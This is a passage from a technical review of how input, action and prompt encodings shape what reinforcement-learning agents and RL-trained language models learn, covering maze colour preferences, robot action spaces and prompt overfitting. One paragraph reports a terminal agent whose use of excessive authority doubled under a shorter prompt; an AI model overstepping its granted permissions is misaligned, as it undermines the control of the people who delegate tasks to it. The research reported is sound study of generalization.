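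This retraining is evidence that presentation can affect goals. The rewards and maze layouts followed the same rules as before, but the pattern of preferences changed with the background. The change wasn't an exact re-encoding, however, because one colour replaced many textures and the background changed in the tests too.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then checked whether each agent behaved consistently across tests. An agent that relies on the green channel should choose both the green line and the yellow gem over the red line. A regression of the yellow-gem preference on the green-line preference gave an *R*² of 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75), so the green-line preference accounts for 56% of the variation between agents in the yellow-gem preference.

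The correlation supports the channel explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape seems to have mattered to it as well as colour. Both tests also include the red line, so an agent that responds weakly to red lines for any reason will choose the other object both times. This would produce some correlation even if the agent did not rely on the green channel. A more direct check would be to blank out one channel at a time and see whether a trained agent can still find the yellow line.

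Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually influenced their agents' choices in mazes more than colour did.

### Outliers among 512 agents

A white line is bright in all three colour channels, so agents have more ways to find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line against a black background, again changing only the random seed. They then tested the agents on 11 pairs of objects.

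A few agents behaved very differently from the rest. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Two did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel, the only channel in which these lines differ. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour. One agent had no colour preference and was competent in every test.

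A search through so many results will turn up some oddities by chance. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute to noise. But a strong preference measured over 1,000 mazes can't be noise of that kind, because the standard error of each score is at most 1.6 percentage points. If one agent in 512 has such a preference, a group of 100 agents has an 82% chance of containing none.

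### Does the encoding cause the split?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that part of the apparent preference for colour over shape comes from the RGB encoding. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they varied the seed, the object colours and the background but gave every agent RGB images. The agents' choices are consistent with each agent relying on particular channels, but they don't show what the same agents would have learned from a different encoding.

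One pair of conditions comes closer to a re-encoding. The team trained some agents on a yellow line and another 100 on a red line, all with black backgrounds. If nothing else in the maze is pure red or pure yellow, the two tasks are identical except that these colours are swapped. The matching tests are a red line against a yellow gem for the agents trained on yellow, and a yellow line against a red gem for those trained on red.

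Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on a red line not to misgeneralize, because a red line is visible in only one channel. In the red channel, a yellow line looks exactly like the training line, while a red gem has the wrong shape. Yet the agents split roughly evenly between the yellow line and the red gem. This counts against the simplest form of the channel explanation, because the split occurred even though the training goal was visible in only one channel.

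Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not explain this result, but another of their tests may help explain it. When these agents chose between a red line and a green or blue one, they picked the red line more than 80% of the time. If they had simply ignored the other line, they should have hit it by accident more often. This suggests that they steered around it, perhaps because it looked like a wall. A yellow line, like a green one, is bright in the green channel, so some agents may have avoided it for the same reason.

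The seed may also matter because of how networks learn. The red and green values in a yellow line's pixels are always equal, so these pixels change the red and green weights of each first-layer filter by the same amount. If the random initial weights favour one channel, that difference persists, as it does in the fork task, unless the walls or the mouse change it. The agent might then keep the uneven response to red and green that it started with, rather than settle on a channel during training.

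### Retraining with recoded colours

A direct experiment would convert every image to another colour code before it reached the network, train a new group of agents on the converted images, and convert the test images in the same way. For example, the designer could replace the red and green values *r* and *g* with

*u* = (*r* + *g*)/√2  and  *v* = (*g* − *r*)/√2

and leave blue unchanged. This is a rotation of the colour space. It loses no information as long as the software stores the results without rounding them or cutting off negative values. A yellow line now appears only in *u*. Red and green lines are equally bright in *u*, at half the strength of yellow, and differ only in the sign of *v*.

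If agents tend to rely on one channel, they should all rely on *u*, and strong preferences between red and green lines should become rare. If the preferences come from the initial weights instead, the rotation may change nothing. Rotating only the three channels at each pixel makes no difference to plain gradient descent from independent Gaussian initial weights, as with rotated inputs to a fully connected network, but it can make a difference with Adam.

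Halving the red channel would give a clearer prediction. Red's share of the influence would fall from a half to a fifth with gradient descent, or to a third with Adam, according to the fork-task calculation. A deep network with random initial weights won't match these figures exactly, but more agents should prefer the green line to the red one.

HSV, which records hue, saturation and brightness, would be a more drastic change. Pure red, green, blue and yellow differ only in hue, so an agent that found the yellow line by its brightness could not distinguish it from a line of another colour, though it could still distinguish a line from a gem. Hue also creates a new difficulty because it is an angle, which means two nearly identical reds can have values at opposite ends of the scale.

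The experiment also needs a control change that should make no difference, such as swapping the red and green channels. Brown and Young similarly treat red and blue as interchangeable in their maze. Any gap between the original and swapped groups would show how much two groups can differ by chance.

No published study appears to have retrained agents in a recoded colour space and then tested which goals they pursue. The closest work on colour spaces concerns image recognition, and its results are mixed:

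- *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) retrained image classifiers in LAB, which separates lightness from colour. The colours that the networks' units responded to depended on the data, not on the colour space.
- *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) retrained face-recognition networks in HSV. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall, except in the shallowest network, where it was always lower.
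- *Leveraging Color Channel Independence for Improved Unsupervised Object Detection* (2024) had models reconstruct scenes in HSV instead of RGB. On one set of images, they then divided the scene into areas rather than objects. This changes the model's target, not its input.

*Network Randomization* (2019) describes agents trained on inputs whose colours kept changing at random. They could still collect good objects and avoid bad ones of the same shape but a different colour. The layout was fixed, so the agents may have told the objects apart by location. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) introduces a software library that can change what an agent observes without changing the underlying task. Its experiments measure how hard each version is to learn, but a similar tool could help test which goal an agent pursues.

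### How many agents a comparison needs

Agents trained on the same colour encoding can pursue different goals depending on the random seed, so comparing encodings requires training many agents on each one. Testing each agent in more mazes measures that agent's behaviour more precisely, but doesn't show which goals agents trained with other seeds would pursue.

Small groups of runs can mislead even when the experimenter measures only reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly (*p* = 0.0016). In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer also found a significant difference (*p* = 0.031) between two groups of five runs whose true performance was the same.

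Matching the agents' training scores doesn't remove this variation. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents with similar training results reached between about 26% and 67% of their goals in evaluation. The seed can even change the direction of an effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports one behavioural effect as +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three training runs that differed only in their seed.

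A standard formula gives the number of agents needed in each group. If scores have a standard deviation σ between seeds and the true difference between the groups is Δ, an experimenter who accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

*n* = 15.7 σ²/Δ².

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many runs are needed to detect a difference between groups of language models trained by reinforcement. The models' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so detecting a gap of five percentage points takes 16 runs per group, and detecting a gap of two points takes about 99.

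Learned goals can vary much more than that between agents. If half the agents choose the green line 80% of the time and the other half 20%, the standard deviation is 0.3, and detecting a five-point difference in the average takes about 565 agents per encoding. The experimenter can instead classify each agent by the line it usually chooses and compare the share of agents preferring each line across encodings. The table assumes that half the agents prefer the green line under RGB.

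| Share that prefers the green line after recoding | Agents needed per encoding |
|---|---|
| 90% | 17 |
| 80% | 36 |
| 70% | 91 |
| 60% | 385 |

With 100 agents per group, as in most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, a comparison would probably detect a shift from 50% to 70%, but would detect a shift from 50% to 60% only about 30% of the time.

These figures apply to a single planned comparison. If the experimenter tests 14 pairs of objects and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive rises to 51%. Colas and colleagues describe the usual correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold here becomes *p* < 0.0036, which requires more agents.

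Averages can also hide the effect of colour encoding. Under RGB, half the agents might strongly prefer the red line and half the green, while under the rotated code every agent might be indifferent. Both groups would choose the green line 50% of the time on average, so the experimenter also has to compare how much preferences vary between agents.

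## How the choice of action encoding affects learned behaviour

A designer can recode an agent's actions as well as its observations. Some changes only rename the actions and are exact re-encodings, but others add or remove possible behaviour. For example, deleting a "backward" button rules out some routes, and replacing a dial with three fixed settings rules out every other setting. Agents trained before and after such a change face different tasks, even if the reward function is the same.

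### Swapping buttons

Most learners learn equally well whichever order the actions are listed in, as long as the order stays fixed throughout. Swapping two of a typical network's outputs has no effect, for the same reason that shuffling the inputs to a fully connected network has none. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an exception, in which a recurrent network that had learned how to learn by training on control tasks such as pole balancing failed when the actions and observations were reordered.

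Changing what each action label does after training disrupts learned behaviour. *Estimating Q(s,s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients* (2020) compares a learner that estimates the value of actions with one that estimates the value of moving from one state to the next. After the researchers shuffled the action labels, the second learner recovered much faster because it only had to relearn which action led to which state.

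The encoding matters more when a network places actions in a space where feedback on one action also changes the agent's estimates of nearby actions. In *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) learned such a space from each action's effects, which helped agents choose among thousands of recommendations. If a designer sets the positions instead, moving an action changes what the agent infers about it before trying it.

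A renaming can also depend on the state. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) describes an extreme case. In every state, the designer swaps the action that a chosen policy would take with action 1, so the policy becomes "always take action 1". An agent that learned this rule in a few states would follow the chosen policy everywhere. The designer has to know the policy in advance to build this encoding, but ordinary encodings can supply part of a solution in the same way.

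### Following a corridor

Suppose an agent faces along a corridor and observes its heading. Its actions can be absolute (north, east, south, west) or relative (forward, right, back, left). Number the headings and absolute actions from 0 to 3 clockwise from north, and the relative actions from 0 to 3 clockwise from forward. Then

absolute action = heading + relative action (mod 4),

where "mod 4" means that counting starts again at 0 after 3. An agent that faces east (1) and moves right (1) therefore moves south (2). For each heading, every relative action matches exactly one absolute action, so this is an exact re-encoding. But the rule for following a corridor is always "forward" in relative actions, while in absolute actions it is a different action for each heading.

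Suppose all the training corridors face north. A simple agent scores each action by adding two weights, a general one for that action and one for that action at the current heading. All weights start at zero. The heading never changes in training, so both weights receive the same updates and each supplies half the score. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(score). Training stops when the correct action scores 4 more than each of the others, at which point the agent picks it 95% of the time under either coding.

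In an east-facing corridor, the weights for that heading are still zero, so the learned action's lead over each alternative falls to 2. The agent with relative actions goes forward 71% of the time. The agent with absolute actions goes north, into the wall, 71% of the time and follows the corridor only 10% of the time. With a lookup table that had a separate entry for each heading, neither agent would prefer any action in this corridor.

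Whether relative actions are better depends on the goal the designer intended. If the designer wanted the agent to go north, perhaps because the exit is always there, the agent with absolute actions would be right. The agent with relative actions would walk competently to the wrong place, which is goal misgeneralization. The training corridors don't distinguish these goals, and the action encoding affects which one the agent appears to pursue.

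### Seeing and moving in the same frame

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, paired each action coding with both an overhead and an agent-centred view. Their agent shared a grid with a dominant animal and a piece of food. The agent gained 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant animal couldn't see it, and lost 1,000 if the animal could. They trained agents with each combination for 20 million steps, using seven seeds.

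Only the agents with an agent-centred view and relative actions learned the task well. Across all possible starting arrangements, they ate the food in 93% of the cases where this was rewarded and avoided it in 99% of the others. Agents with the same view but absolute actions failed to learn. However, the change to absolute actions was not an exact re-encoding, because the agents did not observe their own heading and would have had to work out from memory which compass direction led to food directly ahead.

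With the overhead view, the input included the agent's heading, so the two action codings were equivalent. Neither group learned efficiently. Labash and colleagues report both 78% and 33% as the share of safe food eaten by agents with absolute actions, so it is unclear how much the coding mattered. They also trained classifiers to judge whether the dominant animal could see the food, and the overhead view worked better for that task. The reinforcement learners therefore seem to have had difficulty turning what they saw into moves.

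### Random movement

An untrained agent acts almost at random, so the action encoding determines what it experiences first. For example, suppose a robot joint has a range from −1 to 1. If each random action sets a target position, the targets spread over the whole range from the first step, with a standard deviation of 0.58. If each action instead shifts the previous target by up to 0.05, the targets have a standard deviation of about 0.29 after 100 steps. If each action sets a torque, the turning force on the joint, the movements differ again because the joint keeps its momentum from one action to the next.

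Coding actions as hand positions instead of joint angles changes the directions an arm explores. If an arm that moves in a plane has two equal links and its elbow is bent at a right angle, small, independent random changes to its two joint angles spread the hand's position 2.6 times as widely in one direction as in the perpendicular direction. Random changes to the hand's coordinates spread it equally in both. Agents using the two encodings could eventually learn the same movements, but they start from different data.

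*On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank et al., 2023) compared 13 action encodings by training 250 PPO agents to control a simulated arm. On a box-pushing task, agents that controlled the hand learned faster and earned more reward than agents that controlled the joints. When the arm only had to reach a point, the two groups learned almost identically.

*Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) found that a "backward" button slowed learning in Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game, probably because random backward moves cancel forward ones. In the more difficult Doom scenarios, however, extra movement buttons improved results. In the Atari racing game Enduro, agents did better with all 18 joystick inputs than with only the necessary ones. The extra inputs made no new moves possible, but duplicate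 inputs do change how often a random agent makes each move.

Kanervisto and colleagues tested a nearly exact re-encoding of the same moves, in which an agent either decides separately whether to press each button or chooses from a list of every possible combination. The two encodings performed about equally well in Doom and Obstacle Tower. Replacing Doom's turn buttons with continuous mouse control prevented learning in all but the easiest scenario, but those agents also used a different software library. In a simple navigation task, agents learned most slowly with continuous control when using one library but not the other. The study compared learning curves, which show how fast agents learned and how well they scored, but not what strategy they used.

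### Torques and targets

A robot agent can command a torque directly, or give a target position to a controller that computes the torque. Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, used the controller

τ = *K*ₚ(*a* − *q*) − *K*ᵈ*v*,

where τ is the torque, *a* the target, *q* the joint's position and *v* its velocity. The two constants set how strongly the controller pulls towards the target and damps the motion. If *K*ₚ is 10 and the joint is at rest, a target of 0.5 produces a torque of 3 at position 0.2 and −3 at position 0.8. An agent can hold the joint at 0.5 by repeating one command, while an agent that controls torque has to respond to the joint's position.

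Because the controller ran once per decision, each target corresponded to one torque in any given state. Apart from limits on the allowed targets and torques, using targets instead of torques renames the actions in a way that depends on the state, as in the corridor. The team trained PPO agents with torque, velocity and position control on standard simulated tasks, using ten seeds and the same default settings throughout. The choice of encoding had a large effect on three tasks and a smaller effect on the others, and no encoding was best on every task.

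The shape of the loss surface only partly explained the differences in performance between action encodings. On Reacher, where a two-joint arm moves to a target, torque control did poorly and its loss surface had many local optima. On a walking task, torque control did better than the alternative even though their loss surfaces looked alike. The accuracy of the gradient estimates didn't explain the results either. Increasing the samples per estimate from 64 to 100,000 helped Reacher agents that controlled position or velocity, but torque-controlled agents still did poorly.

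Schneider and colleagues then gave the Reacher target as joint angles, so that an agent with an ideal position controller could solve the task by copying the target from its input to its output. Torque control still did better, so an action encoding that makes the best policy simple to state doesn't always make that policy easy to learn. They measured only learning performance, so their agents may also have differed in how they moved or would behave in new situations.

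### Switching off a thruster

In *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024) trained 480 PPO agents on two simulated spacecraft tasks and examined the strategies they learned. In one task, the agent flew around another spacecraft to inspect 99 points on its surface, and in the other it approached and docked. Some agents could choose any thrust up to a maximum in each of three directions, while others chose from a set of 3 to 101 fixed values.

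Agents with continuous control could get close to zero thrust but almost never output exactly zero, so they often used a little fuel at every step. With three choices per direction (full thrust either way or none), an agent acting at random turns off all thrust in one step out of 27 on average, compared with about one in a million with 101 choices.

The table shows results with a maximum thrust of 0.1 newtons. Fuel use is measured as the total change in speed that the thrusters could produce. Each figure averages the middle half of the results from ten agents, each tested on 100 random starts.

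| Task and control | Reward | Full success | Fuel use (m/s) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, continuous | 8.73 | 100% | 10.8 | 333 |
| Inspection, three choices | 8.98 | 46% | 5.2 | 335 |
| Docking, continuous | 1.83 | 84% | 11.6 | 1,497 |
| Docking, five choices | 2.03 | 100% | 77.1 | 886 |
| Docking, three choices | 0.61 | 0% | 15.1 | 2,000 |

In the inspection task, agents with continuous actions and agents with three choices earned similar rewards with different strategies. The continuous agents inspected every point, while the three-choice agents used half the fuel and often missed a few points. In the docking task, agents with five choices arrived sooner than continuous agents but used more than six times as much fuel. The five-choice agents could switch off their thrusters, but they kept switching between different thrusts to correct their course.

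These differences don't come from presentation alone, because a short list of thrusts removes the gentle corrections that continuous control allows. The test starts also came from the training range, so the experiment didn't test generalization to starts outside it. It does show that agents with similar rewards can behave differently, which learning curves alone would not have shown.

### From simulation to a real arm

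Moving a policy from a simulated robot to a real one tests it in a new situation. For each action encoding, Aljalbout and colleagues ran the best three of five policies on a real arm. The table shows average success rates in simulation and on the real arm.

| What the agent commands | Reaching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | 100% → 6% | 87% → 4% |
| Changes in joint position | 100% → 86% | 99% → 48% |
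| Joint velocities | 100% → 100% | 97% → 90% |
| Hand positions | 99% → 25% | 100% → 57% |
| Hand velocities | 100% → 43% | 99% → 73% |

Policies that output joint positions broke the robot's motion limits at every step, while those that output joint velocities never broke them in the reaching task. A position target can be too far away to reach in one step, and the real and simulated arms respond differently to such commands. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore found a difference in learned behaviour that affected transfer. But each encoding came with its own controller, which ran several times between decisions on the real arm, so the action spaces were not exact re-encodings of each other.

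*Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with agents that used a camera. In simulation, agents succeeded at picking up a block 98% to 100% of the time with all four action encodings. On the real arm, policies that controlled joint velocities or changes in joint position succeeded in all 12 trials. A policy that controlled changes in the hand's position and orientation succeeded in five, and often dragged the block towards the robot's base before lifting it. One that controlled the hand's velocity never succeeded.

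Hand commands must be converted into joint movements, and this conversion can magnify small errors in the model of the arm. However, Azimi and colleagues ran the real trials with only one policy per encoding, which they chose from two candidates by its success on the real arm. They also adjusted the size of the actions and some control settings, so the 12 trials don't show how much of the difference came from the encoding.

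### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Exploration can't explain differences between models that only imitate recorded demonstrations. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, trained more than 500 such models and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots. Each model predicted a sequence of movements at once, with each position encoded relative to either the start of the sequence or the previous predicted position. Adding up the steps converts one encoding into the other, so they contain the same information.

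Models that coded positions relative to the start did about 10% better on average than models that coded each position relative to the previous one. In the second encoding, prediction errors add up from step to step. Over 60 steps, the worst-case total error is nearly 40 times as large as when positions are coded relative to the start. A one-to-one change of encoding can therefore affect behaviour through the way errors spread, even without any difference in exploration.

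Feng and colleagues also found that relative targets beat absolute ones. With joint control, switching to relative targets raised the average progress score from 71 to 80 for one type of model and from 80 to 88 for another. The encoding was not the only difference, because the models carried out 30 predicted steps at a time with relative targets and 60 with absolute ones. Feng and colleagues chose these numbers because each encoding did best that way. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) reported that relative joint targets raised average success from 34% to 55%.

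The advantage does not hold in every set-up. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) reports that robot hands controlled by increments matched those controlled by absolute targets under one training protocol and fell well behind under another. These increments were added to the previous target, so errors may have accumulated too.

Joint and hand coordinates are harder to rank. *From Foundation to Application* reports average success rates of 55% for joint control and 56% for hand control, but joint control was much better at scanning a barcode, and hand control was much better at squeezing a ketchup bottle. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, joint control usually did better with plenty of data from one robot. Hand control did better when a model learned from two kinds of robot, perhaps because the same hand movement requires different joint movements on each.

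## Language models trained by reinforcement on one wording of a task

When a language model acts as an agent, its instructions, observations and actions are usually all text. A designer can reorder the prompt, rephrase it or rename the actions without changing what earns reward. In most experiments, the version used in training has a large effect on how well the model performs when the wording changes, even though a pretrained model can already read all of the versions.

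### Four formats for the same state

Aissi and colleagues came closest to testing an exact re-encoding in language models, using PPO to train models in two text games. In BabyAI-Text, the agent moves around a grid to follow instructions such as going to a purple box, using six commands that include "turn left" and "pick up". In TWC-Medium, it tidies a room by choosing from a list of possible actions.

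Every prompt contains the goal, the possible actions and a description of what the agent sees. In the household game it also lists what the agent is carrying. The team wrote this information in four formats:

- The plain format puts each item on its own line, starting with the possible actions.
- The reordered format contains the same lines in another order, starting with the goal.
- The tagged format marks the beginning and end of each item, as in an XML file.
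- The prose format runs the items together in ordinary sentences.

Aissi and colleagues assume that every format preserves information, meaning that the best policy reading any one format earns as much as the best policy reading the original goal and observation. An exact re-encoding must meet a stricter condition, that every policy, not just the best one, has an equally good counterpart. A format meets both conditions if it never turns two different states into the same text.

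The prose format for the household game also opens with an instruction to look for things that are out of place and put them away. This text never changes, so it can't help the agent tell one state from another, but it may help a pretrained model work out what to do.

The software computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each permitted action, adjusts it for length, and samples an action with probability proportional to the result. Because the model doesn't write its actions freely, it can't fail by naming an action that doesn't exist.

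### Prompt overfitting

The team trained each model for 500,000 steps with five random seeds. After training on the plain format, two versions of Flan-T5, with 78 million and 780 million parameters, succeeded in the household game more than 90% of the time, up from at most 45% before training. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached about 85%.

In some tests, success fell by more than 30 percentage points when the prompt format differed from the one used in training. The new format was prose in the household game and tags in BabyAI-Text. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting, by analogy with observational overfitting. It occurs when a policy trained on one format earns significantly more reward with that format than with another that carries the same information.

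Two larger models showed smaller but still substantial losses in the household game:

| Model, trained on the plain format | Plain | Reordered | Tagged | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion parameters | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |

Merely changing the order of the lines cost LLaMA 18 points.

These tests are harsher than the strict test, in which an agent trained on tagged prompts would also face new situations in tagged prompts. A lookup-table learner would pass the strict test but fail these, because it has no entries for prompts it has never seen. The losses show that the models did not treat the formats as interchangeable, but not that agents trained on different formats learn different things about the game.

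One result suggests that the training format affects learning. The team also trained separate agents on each of the other formats. The smallest model did very well in BabyAI-Text when it was trained on prose, though it otherwise did poorly there.

### Similar formats or similar states

Aissi and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the models' internal activity across prompts. Different states in the same format had an average similarity above 0.99. The same state in two different formats had a similarity of only 0.38 in the smallest model, 0.47 in the 780-million-parameter model and 0.55 in GPT-Neo. The models' activity therefore depended more on a prompt's format than on its content.

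This pattern predates reinforcement learning. The scores above are from before training, and training on the plain format changed no score by more than about 0.01. The trained models chose correctly between the states most of the time, so a score near 1 doesn't mean that a model confuses them. Unlike Halvagal and colleagues, Aissi and colleagues did not subtract the average activity first, so anything shared by all prompts in one format raises the score.

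The similarity scores don't predict failures well either. In both smaller models, activity on tagged prompts differed most from activity on plain prompts, but the largest reported performance drop in the household game was on prose prompts.

One of the two remedies the team tried was training on a mixture of all four formats. This made success more even across formats, but the models did not match their earlier peak on a single format.

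The other remedy was contrastive training. The agent still earned reward only on plain prompts, but the training objective had an extra penalty based on all four formats:

max(*d*(same state, two formats) − *d*(two states, same format) + 1, 0),

where *d* is the squared distance between two patterns of internal activity. If the same state in two formats is 3 apart and two different states in one format are 2 apart, the penalty is 2. It reaches zero once the same-state distance is smaller than the other by at least 1. Contrastive training raised the similarity between formats to about 0.81 in both Flan-T5 models and 0.94 in GPT-Neo.

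A fairer test used a fifth format that neither group had seen, with the sections renamed and reordered and some context added.

| Model | Success on the fifth format, mixed training | Success on the fifth format, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 66% | 76% |

Contrastive training also improved answers to questions about the household game. The model's accuracy at counting objects in a described scene was 9% before training, 13% after training on one format, 25% after mixed training and 52% after contrastive training.

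These models are small and old, and the benefit may not carry over to other settings. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared similar methods in the supervised fine-tuning of four newer models. The contrastive method, which grouped prompts by their correct answer rather than by their meaning, did not reliably make the models less sensitive to wording. On average, 54% of the variation in results came from the interaction between the wording and the particular example, so a wording that helps with one question can hurt with another.

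Sadrieh also found that for 57% of the weights, at least two wordings of a prompt pushed the weight in opposite directions. Averaging these updates cancelled about a fifth of their size, which may explain why mixed training falls short of the single-format peak.

### Newer models

Prompt overfitting can also occur in image generators. *PromptRL* (2026) describes one whose score on a test of following descriptions fell from 0.92 to 0.81 when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. The pretrained generator had done at least as well with paraphrases as with the original prompts, so in this case the sensitivity arose during reinforcement learning.

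*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports a counterexample from agents trained to work in a computer terminal with only the permissions a task needs. One trained agent completed tasks safely 97.63% of the time with its long training prompt and 97.39% with a single line, while the untrained model's rate fell from 61.65% to 57.95%. However, the share of cases in which the trained agent used excessive authority doubled from 0.73% to 1.46%, which is barely visible in the overall success rate. The shorter prompt also left out instructions, so the two prompts differed in content as well as wording.

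Larger changes of interface can reduce generalization more. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The models gained about 40 to 50 points on average in the environment they trained in, but only about 3 in the others.

After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained in BabyAI, the grid world on which BabyAI-Text is based, its score in an online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3 points. Xi and colleagues say this happened because the model had come to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions. The list can't be the whole explanation, because a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same list improved in the shop from 15.3 to 28.4. The experiment also doesn't isolate presentation, since the environments differ in their tasks and in the knowledge they require.

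### Card values and compass directions

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning makes models less dependent on the training wording than supervised fine-tuning does. The best-known evidence is from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, two tasks whose rules could change between training and testing.

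In a card game, the model has to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through a city. It chooses compass directions in training and relative directions, such as "left" and "slightly right", in the test. The prompt always states the current rule.

The team first gave all the models some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either reinforcement or supervised training, with equal computation for each. The table shows results under the new rules, as the share of card games solved and the share of correct navigation steps.

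| Task and input | Before further training | After reinforcement | After more supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The change in the card rule alters which equations are correct, so it is not a re-encoding. Two kings and two twos add up to 24 under the training rule but 30 under the test rule. The navigation change is closer to a re-encoding, like the one in the corridor example, but the model could choose from eight compass directions and only four turns, so the actions don't match one-to-one.

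The advantage of reinforcement also depended on how the model was trained. Without any supervised fine-tuning, every reinforcement run on the text card game failed, because the base model rambled and no solution could be extracted and rewarded. After too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement could not restore performance under the new rule. During reinforcement, the model could also revise its answer after feedback from the scorer. Success under the new card rule rose by 0.48 points when Chu and colleagues allowed one verification attempt, and by 5.99 points when they allowed ten. Part of the benefit may therefore come from practice at correcting mistakes.

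### Old names for the same actions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) investigated why the supervised models failed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban moves were called up, down, left and right. In the tests, the prompt assigned letters, numbers or arbitrary symbols to the same four moves, which is an exact re-encoding.

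A model fine-tuned on correct moves solved 98% of puzzles when the moves had their original names and none when they had new ones. To find out whether the model had lost the skill or only used the wrong names, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" environment in which the prompt told it to answer with numbers but the software accepted only the original names. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it had kept the skill and ignored the instruction.

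The model behaved this way because the names and definitions of the moves stayed the same throughout training, so it could reach the right answer without reading that part of the prompt. Lin and colleagues then replaced the four move names with random words in each training example. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, including versions that also learned from written-out reasoning.

| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake environment |
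|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Supervised, random names | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 0% |
| Supervised with reasoning, fixed names | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 3% |
| Supervised with reasoning, random names | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Reinforcement, fixed names | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning was far more robust than plain supervised training when both used fixed names, which agrees with Chu and colleagues. But the reinforcement-trained model's performance still depended on the names, and supervised training with random names did better. That comparison is uneven because Lin and colleagues did not use random names in reinforcement learning. They also selected each model's checkpoint partly by its scores on these tests.

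The cause of the reinforcement learner's losses is less clear. It never succeeded in the fake environment, so it can't have been using the old names consistently. It may have mixed up the new names, or its reasoning may have worked less well with them.

The same weakness appears in larger supervised models. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the names of actions in 16 environments, keeping the descriptions of what each action does. A 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on recordings of a stronger agent scored 61.2 in an online shop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols.

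Fine-tuning raised a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's success rate in a household game from 22.5% to 46%. When symbols replaced the names, the fine-tuned model succeeded 13% of the time and the original model 27%. Models without this training usually still performed well, but GPT-5 mini's score in a shopping task fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when symbols replaced the names.

By contrast, *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports that supervised models relied increasingly on particular names as training continued, while the accuracy of reinforcement learners stayed more stable.

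Random names help because when the names change but the correct moves stay the same, the model has to read the definitions to earn reward. But they may protect the model only against changes similar to those it has seen. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement on seven versions of the interface to its software tools. The model gained 3.0 points on those versions and 0.3 on others.

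### How much data each method receives

Reinforcement and supervised training usually differ in their data as well as their objectives. With GRPO, a model might generate eight responses to each question, while in supervised training it imitates a single correct response. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested whether the improvement spread to twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

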